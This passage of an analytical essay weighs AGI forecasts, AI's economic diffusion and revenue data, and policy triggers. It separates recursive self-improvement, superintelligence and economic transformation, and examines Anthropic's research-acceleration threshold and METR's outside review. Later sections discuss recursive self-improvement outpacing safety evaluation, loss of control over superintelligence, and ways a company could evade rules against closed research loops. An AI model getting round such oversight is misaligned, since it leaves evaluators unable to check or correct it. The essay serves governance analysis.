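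A better reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redraw a factory's floor plan, a capable AI could study how a company works, connect its old computer systems, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. How much time this saves depends on why adaptation takes so long. If three-quarters of the 40 years went on working out better designs, and the rest on replacing buildings and changing laws, an AI that could produce the designs instantly would still leave ten years of work.

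AI could also enter the economy as labour instead of equipment. A newly hired accountant learns where the files are, asks colleagues when something is unclear, and takes over the work without the firm having to redesign itself around her. An AI that could do the same would fit into existing jobs, and once one copy had learned an occupation, a company could run thousands more for the price of the computing. The comparison with electricity would then not apply, because economies take in new workers all the time without decades of redesign.

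This reply depends on AI that can learn a job much as a new employee does, which models with fixed weights do poorly. It is therefore a weak account of today's AI but a much stronger forecast about the AI that supporters of a single path expect. It also implies low wages for people who compete with such AI. If an AI does a job as well as a person and costs $2 an hour to run, few employers will pay a person much more than $2 an hour for the same work.

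A new company can build itself around AI from its first day and take customers from older firms, which is faster than persuading thousands of managers at those firms to reorganise. But a company that starts with 0.1% of a market and doubles its share every year still needs nine years to reach half. In banking and medicine, it also has to get licences and earn customers' trust.

Together, the replies make a repeat of the 40 years unlikely if AI becomes able to act as a general worker. They are much weaker evidence that current models will spread faster than earlier office technology. Narayanan makes an exception for a discontinuity such as RSI, so the dispute over diffusion is partly about what sort of AI will exist.

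### What firms and workers get from AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take another 13 years for every firm to use AI, but adoption rarely follows a straight line. The measure also gives a small shop that tried a chatbot the same weight as a bank that rebuilt its back office.

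Large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

That flat figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which firms adopt a tool long before they know how to benefit from it. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because productivity can rise without raising profits. If every insurer halves the cost of handling a claim, competition may force them all to cut prices, leaving profits where they were. The 37% is also only the share of companies that notice an effect, so the average gain could have grown without changing it.

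In software, productivity gains can disappear before they reach customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Measuring only coding activity would therefore overestimate the economic effect several times over.

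One likely reason is that people need time to check AI's work. Catalini and colleagues argue that growth is now limited by how much time people have to verify what AI produces. If checking takes a fifth of the work on a report, even instant writing makes a team at most five times as productive. The time needed for checking would also explain why the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

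Catalini and colleagues expect that firms facing competition will be tempted to use output nobody has verified. Measured production would then rise quickly while hidden faults accumulated, a condition they call a "Hollow Economy". Having one AI check another would help less than it seems to, because both may miss the same errors. If they are right, even rapid GDP growth would need checking, because some of it might consist of contracts, code and research that later turned out not to work.

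The employment data are more suggestive, at least for young people. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They do not claim that AI is putting people out of work in general, and the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Many of the exposed jobs are in technology, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Firms that need to save money often stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. Comparing younger and older staff at the same company can rule out problems that affect the whole company, but not cuts that fall first on junior hiring. It would help to know whether the gap is widest at firms that use AI most, and whether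 it persists when borrowing is cheap and hiring recovers elsewhere.

If AI is causing firms to hire fewer beginners, that could later slow an economic transformation. Beginners become experts by doing routine work, as Catalini and colleagues point out, and experts are the people who can check what AI produces. A firm that stops hiring junior lawyers saves money now but may have nobody to review the contracts its AI writes in fifteen years, unless AI no longer needs reviewing by then.

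### The same revenue figures read two ways

The most dramatic evidence of adoption is how much customers pay. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which cites the company's stock market filing of 2 November. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), citing the same filing, gives $1.38 billion for a year earlier. OpenAI is still private, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes its figure to a person familiar with what the company told investors. It adds that revenue had nearly tripled in a year.

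Together the two companies took in about $27 billion, or about 0.33% of the roughly $8.2 trillion the US economy produces in a quarter. By this measure, the leading AI companies are still a very small part of the economy.

But the two companies' combined revenue has grown about 5.5-fold, from about $4.9 billion a year earlier. Relative to US output, it would have to double slightly less than five times to rise from 0.33% to 10%, and it doubled about 2.4 times in the past year. If that pace continued, it would reach 10% in about two years, towards the end of 2028. At the latest quarter's growth rate of nearly 50%, it would take about 2.3 years.

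The date changes a lot if growth slows. The table assumes that the economy grows by 5.6% a year before adjusting for inflation, the rate in the advance estimate for the third quarter.

| Combined revenue each year grows | Years until it equals 10% of US output |
|---|---|
| 5.5-fold (past year) | 2.1 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 |
| 2-fold | 5.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 9.7 |

Anthropic's growth already shows signs of slowing. Its revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. The company wrote that it did not expect "comparable rates" of growth to continue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. OpenAI's growth picked up after a slower period, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion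 in Third Quarter* reports.

If revenue doubled half as many times each year as the year before, starting now, the two companies would see 1.2 doublings next year, 0.6 the year after, and so on. The total would never exceed 2.4 doublings, so their revenue would level off at about 1.7% of US output. One year's figures are not enough to distinguish this future from the one in which their revenue reaches 10% in 2028.

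Anthropic is spending as if growth will continue. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. About $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Costs are already rising faster than sales, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss after making a profit in the second quarter.

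Uncertainty about the starting point matters less. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* says OpenAI told investors that its sales in September were running at about $50 billion a year, while another report put the figure at $70 billion. Adding the $20 billion difference to the calculation would bring the two-year date forward by little more than a month. The two companies also count revenue differently, which could change the total noticeably, but hardly by several doublings.

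A larger problem is that GDP measures value added, not revenue. A baker who buys ingredients for $3 and sells the bread for $5 has revenue of $5 but adds only $2. AI companies buy a lot of computing, and OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, so their value added is much smaller than their sales. Adding up revenue can also count the same money twice. If a company charges $100 for a coding tool and pays Anthropic $60 for the model inside it, their combined revenue is $160, though the customer spent only $100. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell worldwide, while the comparison is with US output alone.

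Revenue can also understate the value people get from AI. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies more than a billion people use it without paying, and some of them presumably get value from it. Price cuts can also hide growth in use, since a company's revenue stays the same if it halves its prices and its customers double their use.

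Even if AI really made up 10% of the economy, that would not make it transformative. US health care makes up close to a fifth of the economy and has not had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. Electricity companies' revenue is only a small fraction of the value of what their customers produce with the power. Whether AI is transformative depends on how much more the rest of the economy produces because of it, which sales figures cannot measure.

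### Transformation and superintelligence without each other

AI could change the economy enormously without ever surpassing a competent office worker. Suppose such an AI costs a hundredth as much as a person and gradually takes over half of all work, in offices and, through cheap robots, outside them. If everyone it replaces moves to the other half and is equally productive there, output per person doubles. If the doubling takes 20 years, it adds about 3.5% a year to ordinary growth. Repeating this several times, each time with half of the remaining work, would have an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

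This requires low cost, a wide range of ordinary skills, and above all reliability, since an employer can't leave a machine in charge of payroll if it fails one month in ten. It doesn't require an AI that makes discoveries or beats large organisations at ten-year projects. An AI company could therefore make great progress towards economic transformation while neglecting very hard problems, or the reverse. The weak point in the example is the assumption that displaced workers find equally productive jobs. If they don't, output rises by less but labour's share of income falls by more, which would transform the economy in a different way.

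Superintelligence could also fail to transform the economy quickly, even if its owners want to use it. If finding a new medicine takes four years, and testing and approval take eight, a superintelligence that found the medicine in an afternoon would only shorten the wait from twelve years to eight. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from cases like this.

They underestimate how much a superintelligence could shorten such delays. It could design trials that need fewer patients, find ways to reuse existing factories, and advise a government on which rules slow things down without making anyone safer. Some people would accept its advice eagerly, particularly if a rival country already had. Still, a superintelligence that only gives advice would depend on human builders and officials to act on it, so its effects would arrive only as fast as they could work.

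A superintelligence that controlled robots would be less constrained, and the speed of the transformation would then depend on how long machines take to build more machines. Suppose robots and automated factories start with 1% of today's industrial capacity. They would need six doublings to reach 64%, which would take 12 years if they doubled every two years, or a year and a half if they doubled every three months.

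## What a single endpoint does to forecasts

Two countries could develop the same superintelligence in the same year and still see their factories change ten years apart, if machines could build more machines much faster in one country than in the other. A single forecast date for "AGI" cannot show that gap, and it is often unclear which of the four properties the date refers to. Published dates run from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

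### What the published dates refer to

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, has two well-known questions about AGI. The easier one is about "weakly general AI". An early version of its page, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, called this AGI. The harder one is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* uses the same criteria as the harder question.

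The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts several milestones separately. One is the "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines by what an AI company would do to keep it. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes superintelligence as a later milestone.

Two other groups collect forecasts from experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers a standing panel gave in April and May 2026. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, asking some about tasks and others about occupations.

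| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (original wording) | One system passes a Turing test of the Loebner Silver Prize standard, scores 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten SAT exams, and explores all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge with under 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
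| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it, and passes further tests, including one of robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Futures, Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | May 2031 in the December 2025 model, since moved earlier |
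| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Most panelists agree that a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
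| AI Impacts, occupations | For every occupation, developers could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |

The Metaculus dates come from its list of questions on 26 July 2026, and the AI Impacts dates come from a December 2024 survey. All six forecasts are about what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a system to be on sale at a tolerable price, but doesn't require anyone to buy it. All six milestones could therefore arrive without economic transformation. An Automated Coder would be a large step towards RSI, but its arrival wouldn't show that the loop gain had reached 1.

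Some of the dates also depend on details that have little to do with AI's abilities. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* gave October 2027. By July 2026, the estimate had moved ten months later, although AI had improved very quickly in between. One possible reason is the rule about SAT exams. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and few would remove old exams just to satisfy a forecasting question.

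The labels don't mark successive stages either. The same page gave an expected wait of 42 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Adding that to the October 2027 forecast for weakly general AI gives about April 2031, more than a year before the date Metaculus then gave for the first general AI system. Adding medians is a rough method, and different people may have answered each question. But the order may not be a mistake, because a superintelligence without a robot body could fail a robotics test.

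The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 needs a different correction, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's experts give that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. If AGI does arrive before 2100, they give it a 75% chance of arriving before 2065, which means the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. A footnote in the institute's post gives another definition, which requires AI to beat top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical tasks. That is a higher standard of skill, but it allows more exceptions.

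The AI Futures Project has changed its dates the most. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the group's December 2025 model put the Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. The August 2026 update moved the forecasts slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the group's scenarios, AI automates coding before an intelligence explosion, so a 2027 explosion would bring the Automated Coder forward to 2027 at the latest.

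### How a date for one property becomes a date for another

一色 asks in the headline whether AGI will come in 2031, but the date in the model was for an AI that automates coding. The article treats automated coding as the point at which AGI-like abilities start to appear. A reader who saw only the headline would not know that the date did not cover law, teaching or medicine.

People have treated METR's time horizon the same way. In 2025 METR extrapolated its trend and concluded that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month, if METR's results carried over to real software work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complains that many people took this to mean AI would replace most office workers within five years. METR had scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. They averaged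 3.2, and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Naam now makes a similar complaint using data from inside OpenAI and Google.

Even people who are careful about terms can use one word for two different things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR's report on Anthropic, thezvi distinguishes an AI that fully automates AI research from one that can do all digital tasks, yet he calls both "superintelligence". An AI that could run all of AI research but was a poor lawyer would not meet Bostrom's definition of that word. Thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does.

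### The gap between tasks and occupations

The last two rows of the table should have nearly the same date. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks, such as solving a crossword for fun, are not part of anyone's job.

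AI researchers give very different dates depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and got the medians that Sarma and colleagues report, 2047 for machines doing all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The dates by which the two groups gave a 10% chance were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, a gap of ten years instead of 69.

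The gap remains in a newer survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports medians of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, 56 years apart. The survey's researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute.

AI Impacts asks when developers *could* build the machines, not when employers will use them. The gap between the two dates therefore provides very little information about how slowly AI will spread, although Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including deployment. It is a mistake to quote the gap as evidence that AI researchers expect slow economic change.

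Wording is a better explanation. "Every task" may suggest a long list of separate exercises, like a benchmark, while "every occupation" may suggest a nurse, a judge or a priest, and with them trust, licences and the wish to deal with a person. Respondents may then answer about society, although the survey asked about machines. Researchers could test this guess by asking the same people both questions and having them explain any difference in their answers.

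Different people answered each question, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But if two similar groups give dates half a century apart for nearly the same event, many of them probably have no settled forecast. They seem to work one out when asked, and the question's wording influences it. Their answers also depend on whether researchers ask for the year in which an event reaches a given probability or for its probability by a given year.

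The respondents are also an imperfect sample of expert opinion. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers for the newer survey, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Because the main questions stay the same, changes between surveys are more informative than the forecast dates themselves. Both medians have moved earlier.

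### A worked example

A forecaster wants to know how likely AI is to transform the economy by 2045. All the numbers below are invented. She gives a closed loop of AI research a 60% chance by then. She gives superintelligence a 50% chance if the loop closes, and economic transformation a 70% chance if there is superintelligence.

Someone who treats the four properties as one endpoint might take the first number and forecast a 60% chance of transformation. Someone more careful might multiply along the chain and get 60% × 50% × 70% = 21%. But that is only the chance of reaching transformation through a closed loop and superintelligence, and it leaves out the other routes.

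Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance if there is no closed loop. Suppose also that, without superintelligence, transformation has a 30% chance if there is a closed loop and a 20% chance if there isn't. The four cases then cover every possibility.

| Case | Chance of this case | Chance of transformation in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop and superintelligence | 30% | 70% | 21% |
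| Closed loop, no superintelligence | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Superintelligence, no closed loop | 8% | 70% | 5.6% |
| Neither | 32% | 20% | 6.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 42% |

The forecast is 42%, twice the product of the probabilities along the chain and well below 60%. The product includes only the top row. The single-path forecast leaves out the chance that a closed loop achieves less than expected and the chance that transformation happens without one.

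The difference grows when news arrives. If a company shows that its loop is closed, the single-path forecast jumps to 100%, while the full forecast rises only to 50%. If researchers prove that a closed loop is impossible, the single-path forecast falls to zero and the full forecast only to 30%.

Multiplying the three overall probabilities also gives the wrong answer. In this example they are 60%, 38% (for superintelligence) and 42%, and their product is about 10%, but the true chance that all three happen is 21%. Multiplying them treats the three as independent, but a closed loop makes superintelligence much more likely, and superintelligence makes transformation more likely.

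### When the links are strong

The stronger these links are, the less a forecaster gains by separating the properties. In an example with strong links, the closed loop still has a 60% chance, but each later step has a 95% chance if the step before it happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't.

| | Loose links | Tight links |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 60% | 60% |
| Superintelligence | 38% | 59% |
| Transformation | 42% | 58% |
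| Transformation, if there is a closed loop | 50% | 91% |
| Transformation, if there is no closed loop | 30% | 10% |

If the three are tightly linked, one number is close to right for all of them, and separate forecasts would take extra effort and mostly repeat one another. A common cause, such as the supply of chips, can have a similar effect.

Strongly correlated properties can still arrive at different times. If transformation always followed superintelligence by exactly 20 years, a date that was right for one would be 20 years off for the other. To justify a single date, a forecaster has to show both that each property makes the next likely and that they will arrive close together.

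### Short timelines with slow change

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks many people now expect AGI very soon but expect AI to take a very long time to change the physical world. A decade ago, people who worried about AI often disagreed with people who didn't about when AGI would come. Now some of the unworried expect it within ten years or think it is already here. She suspects the remaining disagreement is mostly about "takeoff", the speed of change after AGI.

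Takeoff used to mean the time from AGI to superintelligence, but both ends of that interval are vague. Cotra instead proposes measuring progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in these fields by 2028, the question is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

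On the "fast" view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. Then it invents in months, weeks or even days what would have taken people centuries. On the "slow" view, AI must also automate the physical side of its own production, including chips, so change is more gradual and visible earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect neither, and think automated science might make progress modestly faster or just keep it from slowing down.

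A single endpoint makes disagreements much easier to see. Suppose one person says AGI arrived in 2026 and another expects it in 2040, but both expect physical technology to speed up tenfold in 2046. Their AGI dates are 14 years apart even though they make the same forecast for the physical world. Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines often mean a milder kind of AGI, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is.

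However, physical technology would be a poor early warning. On the fast view, it barely improves until AI is already far more capable than people, so a forecaster who watched only batteries and rockets would be the last to notice. Cotra's measure is better for judging how AI has changed the world than for finding out what is happening inside an AI company.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the two dates in the opposite order. It gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% overall. Yet experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank as at least a "technology of the millennium" on the survey's scale, with an impact comparable to that of agriculture or greater. Averages and medians don't combine neatly, and the panel may not have checked its answers against each other. Taken at face value, though, the forecasts imply that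 AI might well transform society before it meets the institute's demanding definition of AGI.

### When one date is good enough

A single date is useful because people can remember it, compare it with last year's and argue about it without first agreeing on a list of criteria. It would also work well enough if abilities advanced evenly, which Toner says once seemed possible.

If the four properties arrive within a year or two of each other, using one date for all of them would introduce an error that is small compared with the uncertainty about any one milestone. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, a little over three years separate the Automated Coder from superintelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, a range of 18 years.

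This defence works only for people who already have good reason to expect the properties to arrive together, and whether they will is the most disputed part of the forecast. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers largely agreed that AI would become better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, moving from assistant to autonomous developer. Their predictions diverged after that, and asking each of them only for an AGI date would not have shown where the disagreement began.

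A forecaster's past accuracy can't replace the missing information either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI's progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores will lead to.

### What a separated forecast would contain

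Alexander's forecast comes closest to a usable model. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of being under three years and a 50% chance of being under ten. For comparison, he estimates that personal computers were present in most jobs about 20 years after they became invaluable for most jobs.

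The second estimate lowers the forecast considerably if it is independent of the first. A 25% chance of AGI by 2027 then becomes only about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI is doing half of all knowledge work less than three years later. Someone who heard only the first estimate might expect the chance of reaching that level by 2030 to be close to 25%. The two estimates probably aren't independent, because a very capable AI could help with its own adoption, as Alexander points out. He calls RSI one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and a fuller forecast would estimate it separately.

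Such a forecast would need at least the following:

- A date range for each property, with a test that outsiders can apply. For a closed loop, the test could be a finished successor that no human researcher worked on. For transformation, it could be the pace of physical technology or, as Toner suggests, energy use.
- The chance that each property never arrives, or does not arrive this century, stated separately from its date.
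- The chance of each later property both if an earlier one happens and if it doesn't. The difference between the two shows how strong the forecaster thinks the link is.
- A range for each gap between properties, since a forecaster may be confident about one date and very unsure about the next.

Conditional forecasts of this kind already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave this an 8% chance, or 18% if AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects. They thus thought such an AI would more than double the chance of rapid progress but still leave it unlikely, and a single date for AGI could not have conveyed both judgements.

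Even a simple survey is more informative when it has a separate question for each property. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% said recursive self-improvement already exists, 22% said AGI does, and 6% said superintelligence does. At least four respondents must therefore believe that recursive self-improvement exists but AGI does not. The sample is too small to represent the field, but the answers show that some researchers treat these as different events.

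More questions also give forecasters more chances to be wrong, and a table of guesses can look more precise than a single guess. The AI Impacts results suggest a simple safeguard: ask each forecaster directly for the gap between their dates. Someone who expects machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but every occupation only by 2098 would then have to explain what machines will be unable to do in the 56 years between.

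## What a single endpoint does to policy

Laws, contracts and company safety policies often depend on triggers, which are events that start or end a duty. A forecaster who used one date for all four properties can revise it next year, but a government that ties its rules to "AGI" may have no rule in force when someone uses a model to help make a weapon. It may then spend years arguing about whether AGI has arrived.

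### The charge against AGI as a target

Milton Mueller calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Lindsay complains in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that definitions of AGI range from human-level intelligence, through skill at economically relevant thinking, to a new form of superintelligent life. Officials who agree to prepare for AGI may therefore agree on very little about what they are preparing for.

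Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* argues that AGI is a thought exercise that distracts from better-defined goals within reach. It cites a poll by AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, in which 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. But the poll was about what researchers should build, so it doesn't show that talk of AGI has made any law worse. Companies do have a reason to keep talking about AGI, because the promise of transformative effects on society is central to their pitch to investors, according to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*.

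The charge that a single endpoint mistargets policy is more serious than the charge that it distracts policymakers. Worry about AGI can also lead to funding for testers who find ordinary dangers, but a rule with the wrong trigger fails no matter how closely people attend to the issue.

### A measure for each property

The four properties raise different harms, so they need different measures.

| Property | Main harm | Measures that fit | Possible trigger |
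|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | New models arrive faster than anyone can check them | Outside evaluators in AI companies, protection against theft, limits on closed-loop research | How much AI speeds up research, and how much research runs without people |
| Human-like AI | People take machines for persons, or mistreat machines that have experiences | Disclosure rules, research on AI welfare | Studies of users, and evidence about inner workings |
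| Superintelligence | People lose control of it, or its owner dominates everyone else | International limits and inspections | Tests against strong organisations, or earlier signs that it is close |
| Transformative AI | Workers lose income and governments lose revenue | Income support, taxes that depend less on wages | Employment, pay and labour's share of income |

Tax policy shows why the last row needs its own trigger. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%, and labour's share of income falls from 55% to 40%. Revenue drops from about 23% of output to 21%. If AI has also made the economy more than about 11% larger, the government still collects more money. Total revenue could rise or fall whether or not AI is superintelligent, and a benchmark score would not show which had happened.

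Some dangers don't require any of the four properties. An AI expert only in virology could help a terrorist. Hendrycks and colleagues would track three abilities instead of AGI, including virology and cyberattacks. They want AI companies to test for such skills, train models to refuse harmful requests and check who their customers are, much as companies that synthesize DNA screen orders for known pathogens. They also want companies to protect model weights from theft and governments to know where the most advanced chips are.

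A list of dangerous abilities protects only against the abilities on it. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers autonomous AI, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds it odd that the company left cyberattacks out of its core threats. Also requiring new tests whenever a model scored well above its predecessors on a capability index would give testers a chance to find unlisted dangers.

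### The research loop as a target

Narayanan considers a closed research loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or a threshold of computing power. Inspectors could look for a loop while a company was still building it, by asking who chooses the experiments, who approves a training run and who can stop it. They could recognise superintelligence only by its capabilities, once it had them.

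Computing power is easier to measure, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But if better algorithms triple what developers get from the same chips each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after two years a developer can match a model at the threshold with about a ninth of the computation, and the presumption won't apply to the new model. Training compute is also a poor guide to recursive self-improvement. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so a regulator who tracked only training compute would have missed it.

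A company could get around a rule against closed loops by keeping one employee to approve whatever the AI proposes. AI has so far sped up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, so self-improvement could also become self-sustaining while hundreds of researchers still work there, and the rule wouldn't apply. A regulator would have to measure how much people contribute and how fast the research is going, as well as check whether anyone is involved.

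### Anthropic's threshold and METR's review

Anthropic has set a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, whether or not Claude counts as AGI, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

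The threshold fits the harm because faster research leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Suppose a thorough safety evaluation takes three months. Evaluators have three months to spare if a new model arrives every six months, but if one arrives every two months, the next model is already in use before they finish.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, among others. Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the early-warning threshold, and it invited METR to examine that claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two findings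 are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration," based on her reading of METR's findings and the company's policy (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold may depend on how the threshold is worded. If the overall pace has to double, METR's estimate of 1.9 times is too close to two and too uncertain to tell. If AI alone has to double the pace, Anthropic is probably still short, because METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration implies that AI multiplied the pace by only about 1.6. Rodriguez's description, in which AI does the speeding up, favours the second reading. The evidence behind the 80% is also ambiguous.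 According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and the company's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

The review was also slow compared with the research. METR published its verdict 16 weeks after the date it applied to. At double speed, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in more than seven months. The company had also finished training two newer models, according to The Indian Express, before the public learned that the July ones might have crossed the threshold. If a threshold depends on the pace of research, someone has to monitor that pace continuously.

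Anthropic writes the threshold, can change it, and decides whether the company has reached it. The August report lists new wording for the research threshold since the previous report. According to thezvi, the definitions began as simple statements and have become more specific. More detail can make a threshold easier to check, but a company that rewrites a threshold while approaching it can also move it.

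Outside review helps, but so far it depends on the company's consent. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February report, drew on public evidence and a private supplement that included some results of Anthropic's own monitoring for acceleration. By the autumn METR had much deeper access, but Anthropic could still remove evidence from what METR published. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the full material, and thezvi supports the idea. Lawmakers could then see the evidence without Anthropic's competitors getting it, if Congress kept it secret.

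ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish supports a different remedy, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit. He says METR's work is separate from them but shows why they are a good idea, because reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. An evaluator who was always present would reduce the delay. For the review to be independent, the evaluator would also need the right to publish a warning even if the company objected.

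### A contract that dropped AGI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its biggest early backer, once let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived, and OpenAI's board would decide when that was. The reported test was the ability to earn $100 billion in profits. Because the test measured profit, a company could pass it by selling advertising with a mediocre chatbot, or fail it with a highly capable AI that cost too much to run.

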